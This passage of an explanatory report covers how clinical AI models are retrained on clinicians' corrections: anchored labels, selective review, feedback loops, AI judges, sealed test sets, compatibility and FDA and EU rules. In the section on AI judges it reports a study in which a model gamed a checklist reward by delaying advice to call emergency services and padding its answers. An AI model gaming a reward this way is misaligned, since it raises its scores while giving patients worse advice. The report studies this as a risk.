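These limits could select the wrong errors. In the radiotherapy example, the bladder outline that is 2 mm too small all round has a Dice score of about 0.92, so its correction enters the retraining set. The outline with a 10 mm bulge scores above 0.99, so its correction is left out, even though the bulge is potentially the more dangerous error. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* also warns against judging clinical acceptability by the Dice score alone.

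Clinicians can grade the importance of an edit directly. In *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume*, two senior oncologists agreed on whether each outline needed no correction, a minor one or a major one. An outline that missed a clinically important area counted as needing a major correction, whatever its Dice score.

Updated outlining models can perform better in routine care. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* reports that a rectal cancer system's Dice score for target outlines was 0.88 in its first generation and 0.93 in its second. But the two generations were different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much an update gains from clinicians' corrections.

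### Choosing which images experts label

In active learning, the software chooses the cases that experts label next. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, tried this at a hospital in Seoul with a model that finds signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They started with 81 labelled images and added 50 in each of eight rounds, which was the most that two ophthalmologists could manage.

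They compared four ways of choosing the images. A hybrid method took the 35 images with the lowest model confidence and 15 at random. A "dropout" method combined low confidence with how much the model's answers varied when parts of it were randomly switched off. The table shows detection accuracy (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect), averaged over three repeats:

| Labelled images | Random | Lowest confidence | Hybrid | Dropout |
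|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At first the model was too poor for its confidence to be useful, so random selection worked best. With 431 labelled images, the hybrid method was ahead of random selection, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Its score matched the 0.40 reached with all 481 images, which would reduce labelling by about 10% at best.

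The ophthalmologists normally edit boxes that the AI has already drawn. In a comparison on 36 images, this did not clearly save time (the 95% interval runs from 7 seconds faster to 14 seconds slower per image). But they confirmed more lesions with the AI's help, mostly microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors easily miss. Kim and colleagues count this as higher sensitivity, but they didn't measure how many of the extra lesions were false.

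### Disagreements, rare cases and lost skills

Kim and colleagues require two clinicians to review flagged images. The second should start from scratch, because when both edit the same AI draft, their edits may match because of the draft. According to *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, pelvic outlines tend to vary less between clinicians who adjust an AI's outline than between those who draw their own.

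If two clinicians still disagree, the clinic can ask a third to decide or leave the case out. For a yes-or-no question, it can also keep the disagreement in the label. For example, if two of three doctors would stop apixaban before a procedure, the clinic can train the model towards a probability of two thirds for stopping it. This doesn't work for a written plan, because a mixture of two reasonable plans may be unsafe.

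Rare cases need to be handled separately. Suppose three of 3,000 training examples involve a blood thinner that is mentioned only in an outside letter. The model can improve on average without learning from them. Repeating each one 20 times would raise their share to about 2%, but the model might then memorise those three letters instead of learning to look for drugs. Invented cases with other drugs and different wording would probably teach it more, and a fixed rule could protect patients in the meantime.

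Fine-tuning can also damage skills the model already had, because it changes numbers that the model uses for every patient. Training on a batch of knee cases could make summaries of pregnancies worse. Mixing older examples with the new ones reduces this risk. Kim and colleagues retrain on all their earlier labels in every round. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma* (Han, Eldaly and Oyelere, 2025) adds relabelled errors to the existing training set of a breast cancer model. Jeong and colleagues use low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original numbers fixed and train a small set of extra ones, so the clinic can remove the adapter if the update goes badly.

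An average score can hide poor performance in one group of patients. The third version of the head-injury model had an AUC of 0.90 overall, 0.93 at one hospital campus and only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied about a quarter of the patients. When the team gave the two campuses equal weight in training, the lower score rose to 0.80 and the higher one stayed at 0.93.

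## How reviewed data can mislead the next model

A score can also mislead because the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose stage one makes an error in 10% of its summaries, and reviewers accept 40% of those errors but never spoil a correct summary. Out of 1,000 summaries, the log would contain:

| What happened | Summaries | What the log records | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer approves | 900 | Correct | Right |
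| AI wrong, reviewer fixes it | 60 | Error | Right |
| AI wrong, reviewer approves | 40 | Correct | Wrong |

The error rate in the log is 6%, but the true rate is 10%. The reviewers saw the AI's draft first, so all of their labels are anchored to it, and the 4% of labels that are wrong are for cases the model also got wrong.

Random mistakes would do less damage. If typing errors made 4% of labels wrong, 24 out of 25 blood-thinner cases would still be labeled correctly. Here, 40% of the labels for the cases the AI gets wrong repeat its error. If those cases have something in common, such as a drug named only in an outside letter, retraining teaches the model that leaving the drug out is often correct. The model might still improve, because 60% of those labels are right. But physicians in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of the errors, and at that rate most of those labels would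 be wrong.

The same labels distort any accuracy test that uses them. The current model scores 94%, although it is right only 90% of the time. A perfect new model would score 96%, because it would disagree with the 40 wrong labels. A model that fixed the 60 recorded errors and kept the other 40 would score 100%.

If the clinic knows from planted errors that its reviewers catch 60% of errors, it can divide the observed error rate of 6% by 0.6 to recover the true rate of 10%. This calculation doesn't identify which 40 labels are wrong.

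### Errors that no reviewer sees

Selective review creates a different gap. If clinicians review only the summaries that the current model rates as uncertain, the next model gets no corrections for errors in the rest. Suppose the current model rates 200 of the 1,000 summaries as uncertain and gets 40 of them wrong, then rates the other 800 as confident and gets 40 of those wrong too. Half of all the errors never enter the data, however careful the reviewers are.

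Now suppose clinicians also review a random 10% of the confident summaries. On average they find four more errors, so the log has 44 errors in 280 reviews, or 15.7%. This is far too high, because uncertain cases are overrepresented. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for that:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *wᵢ*/*pᵢ*

The sum runs over the reviewed cases. *N* is the total number of cases, reviewed or not, *wᵢ* is 1 if the AI was wrong in case *i* and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the selection rule sends that case to a clinician. Each confident error found counts as ten because its chance of review was 0.1, so the estimate is (40/1 + 4/0.1)/1,000, or 8%, which matches the true error rate.

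The method works because a wrong case with a review chance of *p* adds 1/*p* to the sum with probability *p*, so its average contribution is one. If *p* is zero, the case never adds anything, and weighting can't correct for its absence. Every case therefore needs some chance of review, and the clinic has to know what that chance was. Corrections from extra summaries that a reviewer opens because they look odd may be useful, but they don't belong in this estimate.

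The estimate is also unreliable when summaries have a very small chance of being reviewed. With the 10% sample, it would typically fall between about 4% and 12%. If clinicians reviewed only eight of the 800 confident summaries, they would find no error about two thirds of the time, and the clinic would then conclude that its error rate was 4%.

The clinic can apply the same weights in training, so each reviewed confident case counts as ten. Weighting doesn't correct for anchoring, though. If reviewers accept 40% of the errors they see, the 8% error estimate drops to 4.8%.

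*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examined this problem with models that predict laboratory results to avoid wasteful tests. If a doctor skips a test because of the prediction, there is no result to check the prediction against. The researchers made the alert appear partly at random and then weighted the observed results. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance.

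### Two comparisons that disappear

A correction can hide what the pipeline would have done without it. Suppose the clinic had a checkpoint after stage two, and the reviewer added a slow bleed from the gut to the diagnoses. Stage three then ordered a blood count. It might have ordered one anyway because the woman was tired, but it never ran on the uncorrected list. The clinic therefore can't tell from this case whether the checkpoint was necessary, and it needs to know that before reducing review.

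Successful treatment can also hide an outcome. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 50 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 20 of those 50 cases. The record then shows 30 correct warnings and 70 apparent false alarms. Because 20 of those 70 warnings were in fact correct, the model looks less accurate than it was.

Monitoring a model only on untreated patients still gives biased results if the method ignores how those patients were selected. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses a sepsis alert as an example. Doctors are more likely to give antibiotics to patients who seem at high risk, so the untreated patients don't represent patients as a whole.

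Retraining on data with this bias can harm patients. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), replacing a risk score that already influences care leads to miscalibration. For example, a new model may learn that patients with a certain pattern of blood results usually do well, when they did well only because the old model's warnings got them treated. Once the new model replaces the old one, those warnings stop and similar patients may go untreated.

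### Simulated feedback loops

Researchers have mostly studied these loops by replaying old hospital records with invented rules for how clinicians respond to the model. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 intensive care stays in which about 10% of patients died. In their simulation, a false prediction of death could lead clinicians to switch a patient to palliative care. The patient then died, so the record seemed to confirm the prediction.

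With each update, the model wrongly predicted death for more patients. The cut-off above which it predicted death had moved, but its ranking of the patients had barely changed, so its AUC stayed almost flat.

In another run, a model left unchanged since 1997 outperformed one retrained every year on the corrupted outcomes. With clean outcomes, yearly retraining was much better. Retraining on only the latest year's data was among the worst options, because it discarded the outcomes recorded before the model was in use. False alarms grew more slowly when the simulated clinicians followed the model less often.

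Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the model appears to predict a larger share of deaths after deployment than before. A sudden improvement may mean that its predictions have started to cause the outcomes.

The same team's *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could find the corrupted labels. On credit-risk data, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. On income data, labels corrupted by the model were harder to find than randomly corrupted ones.

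One result from the 2022 study supports random review. A model that started with a 20% false positive rate but had half its errors corrected at random deteriorated less than one that started at 10% with no corrections. Random correction also removes errors the model made with confidence, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only borderline ones.

Most of these experiments assume that clinicians always follow the model and that every false prediction of death comes true. They are worst cases and don't predict what would happen in a typical hospital.

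Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients to simulate the opposite problem, in which correct warnings prevent the outcome. In one experiment, 5% of correct warnings about death in intensive care saved the patient. They then retrained the model once, with its cut-off reset to catch 90% of deaths. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), the version published that year gives a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after retraining.

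Prevented deaths may explain only part of that drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly cleared would die from neglect. If about 10% of patients would otherwise die, that assumption changes roughly as many outcomes as the successful warnings do. It also adds deaths among patients who look healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to raise many more false alarms.

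One model can also make data less reliable for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning system for kidney injury that also prevented some later deaths. Even at the system's lowest simulated success rate, a new model for predicting death had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63.

Evidence from a working hospital suggests less harm. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers estimate that about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and they used that figure to simulate retraining. Each round lowered AUC by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up. This is a conference poster about one model, and the retraining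 was simulated, but the assumptions about clinicians came from observation.

### Records that AI has already written

A summary that Dr Shah approves becomes part of the patient's record. At the next visit, stage one may treat "under cardiology follow-up, stable" as something a doctor wrote, which gives the incomplete account a second source. This can happen without retraining, but if a developer later trains a model on such records, the omission also becomes part of a training target.

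He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme case in which every model after the first learned only from AI-written notes. They trained a language model on real clinical notes, used it to write new notes, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process. In one collection, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first generation of AI notes and 222 in the fourth. In radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation. The rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%.

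Some of these experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and all of them trained the later generations without any real text or human edits. Hospital records always contain some real text or human edits. But the loss of 29% of medical terms in the first generation suggests that rare findings can disappear early. With a newer and larger model, the total vocabulary of eye-clinic notes more than tripled while terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%, so the rise in the number of different words would have looked like an improvement.

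He and colleagues found that generating more synthetic notes didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in real ones and filtering for quality helped preserve variety. A clinic should therefore keep its original letters, test results and hand-written notes in every training set.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a milder loop in image recognition, where the model supplied half or more of the new labels and the rest were genuine. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points over 90 rounds as the training set grew, but the model also became more biased towards answering "dog". This bias grew faster when the model supplied more of the labels. A clinical model could likewise become more accurate on average while its bias grows.

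### AI judges as labellers

Clinicians can't label text as fast as AI produces it. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for over a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use AI judges to grade outputs, and some train models on the grades.

An AI judge's blind spots enter the labels as directly as a hurried clinician's anchoring does, though the judge isn't anchored in the same way. The most worrying blind spot for the clinic is omissions, which judges detect little better than chance. Suppose stage one writes two drafts, and only one mentions apixaban. A judge that can't tell which draft is more complete will choose by something else, such as length or tone. If it chooses by tone, training will improve the tone and raise the judge's scores without correcting the omission.

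The model may also learn to raise its score without improving its answers. In a consultation study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, the reward was the sum of points for checklist items. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, judged by physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on.

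This can happen without changing the model. A team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score also selects for whatever the judge misses. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by the judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. It also lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

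Judges can also be too strict or too lenient. In ClinTraj, the judge rated far more decisions unsafe than clinicians did. In a paediatric evaluation, when judges were asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe. Adding judges may not help much, since judges from different model families can make the same errors.

Several developers have trained clinical models on judge scores and reported better benchmark results. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study that prospectively compared judge labels with clinician labels using clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest study compared physician-revised checklists with automatically drafted ones, but only on benchmarks.

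A proper comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same cases, with equal numbers of labels and equal computing power, so that only the source of the labels differed. Until somebody does this, we won't know how much a clinic loses by replacing its clinicians' labels with a judge's. A clinic can still use a judge for narrow questions, such as whether each drug in the record appears in the summary.

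### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is a random sample that clinicians label without seeing the AI's answer. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, the clinic needs about 384 cases, which would take clinicians 64 hours at ten minutes each. Clinicians also make mistakes, so where a clinician's summary differs from the AI's, a second clinician should choose between them without knowing which one the AI wrote.

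The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues suggests a variation in which clinicians record an opinion just before they see the model's prediction and another just after. The difference measures how much the prediction changes their opinion. Because this interrupts their work, it is practical only for a fraction of patients, chosen at random.

The clinic can recover the first lost comparison by running an uncorrected copy of the pipeline in the background. When Dr Shah edits a summary, the live pipeline continues from her version and the copy continues from the original. The copy must have no way to send orders or messages, and reviewers mustn't see its output before they decide. The copy costs little to run, but a clinician still has to judge the results, and judging 200 of them at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

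The copy is informative only until the patient's care changes. If Dr Shah's correction leads to a blood count, the result enters the record, and the copy's input at the next visit will include evidence it might never have requested. A background run also can't measure how the AI influences clinicians, because they never see its output.

Every label should carry a tag that identifies its source. A reasonable way to use the tags is:

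| Source of the label | For training | For measuring the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who hasn't seen the AI's answer | Yes | Yes, if the case was chosen at random |
| Clinician's edit of an AI draft | Yes, if the record supports it | Only after adjusting for selection and missed errors |
| Approval without an edit | With a low weight | Only after the same adjustments |
| AI judge | For narrow questions, with random audits | No |
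| Outcome, such as a bleed | Yes, with a note of any treatment after a warning | Yes, with the same caution |

The tags are easy to store, but it is harder to decide what to do with doubtful labels. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, the best simple remedy was to drop every new case in which the model had predicted death. This also removes many of the sickest patients, whom the next model needs as examples. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model information about which patients had already had a prediction acted on, but it came to rely too heavily on that information. In the clinic, dropping all unedited approvals would leave mostly summaries that needed changes, and the next model might learn to add things to summaries that were already complete.

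Outcomes are valuable because reviewers' opinions can't bias them, but they arrive slowly and are incomplete. Most patients who take naproxen with apixaban for two weeks won't have a serious bleed, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the prescription was safe. The only sure way to observe the outcomes that treatment prevents is to withhold some correct warnings at random. That may be acceptable for an alert about an unnecessary blood test, but not for one about a dangerous drug combination. For serious risks, the clinic has to rely on blind review of whether what was known at the time justified the warning.

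## Testing and releasing an updated model

Suppose the clinic's developer has collected six months of corrections and wants to replace summary model 4.1, which left out the apixaban, with a retrained version 4.2.

### Freezing the data and sealing a test set

The developer first freezes the data by picking a cut-off date and saving the exact records, labels and label sources, so that someone can later repeat the training run or trace a fault. Corrections that arrive after that date go into the next version.

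Before training starts, the developer also sets aside a sealed test set, which nobody uses until version 4.2 is finished. Clinicians label these cases without seeing the AI's answers. All of a patient's visits must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise version 4.2 could train on one visit by the woman with the swollen knee and then get another of her visits right in the test because it had memorised her cardiology letter.

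Dr Shah's correction belongs in a regression set, a collection of known failures that the developer reruns on every version to see whether an old fault has come back. It can't go in the sealed set because it helped shape the update.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a head-to-head comparison in which the assessors don't know which version wrote which output. They also want the developer to set the pass mark in advance and to assess harms and patient subgroups separately. Suppose the comparison on 1,000 sealed cases looks like this:

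| | 4.2 right | 4.2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **4.1 right** | 860 | 40 |
| **4.1 wrong** | 80 | 20 |

On 1,000 test cases, version 4.2 is right 94% of the time and version 4.1 is right 90% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points. If 250 cases gave the same proportions, the interval would be −0.3 to 8.3, and the clinic couldn't be confident of any gain. But at ten minutes a case, labeling 1,000 cases takes clinicians 167 hours, so the developer has a strong incentive to reuse them.

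### Why a sealed set wears out

Suppose the developer had trained 20 versions, each correct 90% of the time, tested them on those 1,000 cases and kept the one with the highest score. If their errors were independent, that score would average about 91.8%, with the extra 1.8 points due to luck. Versions of one model share many errors, so the inflation would probably be smaller in practice, but it grows with the number of versions tested.

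Reading the failed cases damages the test more. If the developer sees that version 4.2 missed warfarin in a dentist's letter, it can add an instruction about dentists' letters and run the test again. The score rises, but the instruction may rarely help outside the test set.

Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating cases in and out doesn't solve this by itself. They would base release decisions on cases that played no part in choosing the version, or on a preset protocol that limits what developers learn from repeated tests. The clinic could keep one set of cases for everyday development and a second for testing only the finished version. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" on the second set, they learn much less than they would from a list of failures, so the set should stay useful longer.

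### More accurate, but worse with a reviewer

A reviewer learns where a model tends to fail and checks those cases more carefully, but an update can change where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

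They measure this with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

For the clinic, *C* is 860/900, or 0.956. A score of 1 would mean that the update introduced no new errors.

Whether the 40 new errors matter depends on where they fall. Suppose most of version 4.1's errors involved patients with letters from outside hospitals, so reviewers now check those summaries closely and pass the others quickly:

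| Patients | Reviewers catch | 4.1: errors made | 4.1: errors missed | 4.2: errors made | 4.2: errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with an outside letter | 70% | 80 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| 800 without | 10% | 20 | 18 | 50 | 45 |
| All | | 100 | 42 | 60 | 48 |

Version 4.2 makes 40% fewer errors, but more of them get past the reviewers.

The overall score is a poor indicator of this. Two versions with accuracies of 90% and 94% can't score below 0.933, however their errors overlap, and in the readmission example the lowest possible score is about 0.98. The clinic should also calculate the score for the patients on whom reviewers trust the model most. In that example, the score is 740/780, or 0.949, for patients without an outside letter and 1 for those with one.

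Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in an online game. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the answer computed, in which case they neither earned nor lost money. The AI made its errors on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, and workers could learn this pattern from the result of each round.

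Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did worse than those whose AI never improved if the update introduced new kinds of error, and better if it didn't. Under the pay rules, a player who knew every original error would earn 3.2 cents a round, but only 0.2 cents if all the new errors occurred in other situations and she didn't notice.

The game was designed so that workers had no expertise in the task, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how large the effect would be in medicine. Their scores also recovered as they learned the new pattern. Dr Shah might take much longer, because nobody tells her after each summary whether she was right. Planted errors that resemble version 4.2's new faults could teach her faster.

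Ordinary training doesn't ensure that an updated model is compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. With more data, a simple statistical model's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. A small neural network's compatibility score was 0.76. Most real updates add proportionally less data, so they may change the model less.

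Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

*L*꜀ = *L* + *λD*

*L* is the ordinary loss. *D* is the same loss, counted only on cases the old model got right, so *λ* = 1 makes those cases count double. In tests of this method, developers could often gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which would suit a clinic poorly if several reviewers share one queue.

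The penalty is also risky when labels are anchored to the old model's output. If reviewers approved an omission, the old model counts as correct, so the penalty trains the new model to repeat the omission.

### New summaries, old later stages

Stages two and three were using version 4.1's summaries, so even a better summary can cause errors in those stages. For example, version 4.2 might write "anticoagulated" where stage three's drug rule checks for "apixaban".

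Suppose stage three writes an acceptable plan from 95% of version 4.1's correct summaries but only 88% of version 4.2's. The share of cases with both a correct summary and an acceptable plan would fall from 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) to 82.7% (0.94 × 0.88). The developer therefore has to test stage one alone and then the whole pipeline, up to the prescription and the message. If it has also retrained stage three, it should test all four combinations of the old and new versions of the two stages, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.

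### Silent running, a few sites and a way back

In a silent run, version 4.2 processes live records but reviewers see only version 4.1's summaries. The run can reveal problems that don't appear in older test cases, such as a new letter format that the software can't read.

Software can compare the two summaries and send a clinician only the cases where they list different drugs, diagnoses or results. In the sealed set, this would catch the 120 cases where only one version was right, if the error involved a drug, diagnosis or result. It could miss the 20 where both were wrong. The method is good for choosing between versions but underestimates how often either fails.

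A silent run can't show how reviewers will respond, so the next step is to release the model to one or two sites. At least one of them should receive many outside letters. Randomly assigning patients to versions would give a fairer comparison, but each reviewer would have to learn both versions' error patterns at once. Randomizing by site avoids that problem but requires more sites. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded offline comparison and a monitored release for a narrow, low-risk change. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they want a prospective evaluation in the actual workflow.

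Cases already waiting at a checkpoint should finish on the version they started with. If a correction triggers a rerun on a different version, nobody can tell which changes came from the correction.

The clinic has to store the old model with its prompts, settings and rules, and practise switching back to it. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should guarantee that the old version stays available. The clinic should also decide in advance what would make it switch back. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that a release should be reversed when clinical performance is poor, even if an AI judge's scores have improved.

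Switching back to version 4.1 doesn't remove version 4.2's summaries from patients' records or recall its prescriptions. Somebody has to use the version field in the log to find the affected patients. Reviewers also have to adjust to a rollback, as they would to any other update. If they stopped checking outside letters closely while version 4.2 was live, they will miss more of version 4.1's errors than they did before the update.

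### When an update should restart full review

A retrained model should return its stage to full review, as any new model would, but smaller changes can justify less:

| Change | What clinicians review before release |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, new use, or new type of patient | Every output of that stage, and the final prescription and message |
| New line in the prompt | Outputs that differ from the old version's in a drug, diagnosis or result |
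| Fixed rule that only adds a warning | Outputs with the new warning |
| Repair that leaves every test output identical | The usual random sample |

Under this rule, a service such as Doctronic's would return to its first phase after its model changed. Nobody has tested these categories, and a clinic following the second row would have to run both versions for a while.

Restarts also limit how often updates make sense. If each restart requires 500 reviews at five minutes each, it takes about 42 hours of reviewing. A clinic with 1,000 outputs a month and monthly updates would be under full review half the time, so a few larger updates a year may be better.

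### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A change control plan lets a manufacturer get that permission in advance. Under a law from December 2022, changes that follow an authorised plan do not need a new application.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. It recommends three parts, which for stage one might look like this if FDA regulated it as a device:

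| Part of the plan | What it contains | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific planned changes | Retrain on corrected summaries up to four times a year |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks | Fewer missed high-risk drugs on 1,000 sealed cases, and no subgroup worse by more than two points |
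| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce them | New errors where reviewers trust the model; full review after release |

An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. The clinic couldn't meet that standard with its own records alone. Changes made under a plan must also keep the device's intended use, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version explains when a change still needs a new submission.

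The guidance leaves a gap for language models. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that it sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. They add that a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI, which suggests re-running benchmarks on modified devices, doesn't specify what evidence is needed for an update that an AI judge selected.

### Learning systems and modifications in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 addresses the feedback loops that corrections can create. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

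That wording clearly covers a model that changes itself during use. It is less clear whether the wording covers version 4.2, which the developer retrained offline and then locked, even though approved omissions can bias both kinds of model in the same way.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the developer didn't foresee it at the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes the developer planned at the first assessment are exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan, but the instructions for use must list them.

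None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a device already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, which could give its manufacturer a reason to put off a useful update. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

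The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing device law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's overlapping requirements can be limited. A separate Commission proposal would go further by moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where, as Osborne Clarke explains, the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) dates this proposal to 16 December 2025. The Omnibus didn't make that move. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, says the requirements therefore still apply directly, through a single assessment that covers both laws.

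### Locked versions and continuous learning

Both sets of rules allow for models that keep learning, but there is little sign of them in clinics. Healthcare Dive reported in its coverage of FDA's December 2024 guidance that AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change during use. FDA could have authorised a continuously learning device since then, because the guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that need a human step. Even so, permission to learn automatically wouldn't prove that a device learns from its users' corrections.

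Locked versions are useful in a staged pipeline because there is a fixed model to test, approve or restore. If the model changed after every edit, Dr Shah could never be sure that what she learned about its errors last week was still true.

### Tools outside device regulation

Many clinical AI tools never go through any of this. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative work and some electronic records from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some decision support for clinicians, provided, among other conditions, that the software doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In the EU, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a tool that only transcribes a consultation may not qualify.

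The clinic's pipeline would be hard to classify because stage four's appointment reminders look administrative, while stage three recommends drugs. The pipeline's developer might argue that it falls outside device law because Dr Shah can review the basis for the naproxen prescription, but the summary on her screen doesn't mention apixaban. If the pipeline did fall outside device law, version 4.2 could go live without any device regulator seeing the test results, and the clinic itself would have to demand them from the developer.

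## Who answers for an error that a clinician approved

If no regulator has seen a model's test results, a reviewer's approval may be the only record that anyone judged an output safe. If that output harms a patient, the patient's lawyer will probably find the approval first.

People disagree about how much responsibility a clinician should bear for an error they approved. Defenders of checkpoints compare them to the supervision of a trainee, where a named doctor reviews the work and answers for it. Critics say checkpoints shift blame from the company that built the model to a clinician who had little chance of finding the error.

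### The case for a named clinician

Medical Protection (2025), a defence organisation for doctors and dentists, gives the usual reasoning, which is that a human reviewer brings professional judgment, knowledge of the context and accountability. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies that call for physician oversight and accountability whenever patient care involves AI.

A reviewer who must answer for an output has a reason to read it before signing, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. Dr Shah could also phone the woman and ask whether she still took apixaban, which the software couldn't do.

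Many doctors seem to accept this responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents said that the clinician alone was responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and none held the developer solely responsible. Patients in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* spread the responsibility more widely. For a misdiagnosis, 76% would hold the hospital accountable, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer.

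The comparison between AI and a trainee is weakest after an error. A hospital can discipline a trainee who keeps missing blood thinners, and a professional regulator can suspend the trainee. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that software companies face no comparable mechanism. This claim seems too strong for regulated devices, which an authority can order off the market, but it fits the many tools outside device law.

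### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In the BMJ analysis *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that regulators have made clinicians the final guarantors of systems they can't reliably check.

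The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the general pattern the "moral crumple zone". When a whole system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

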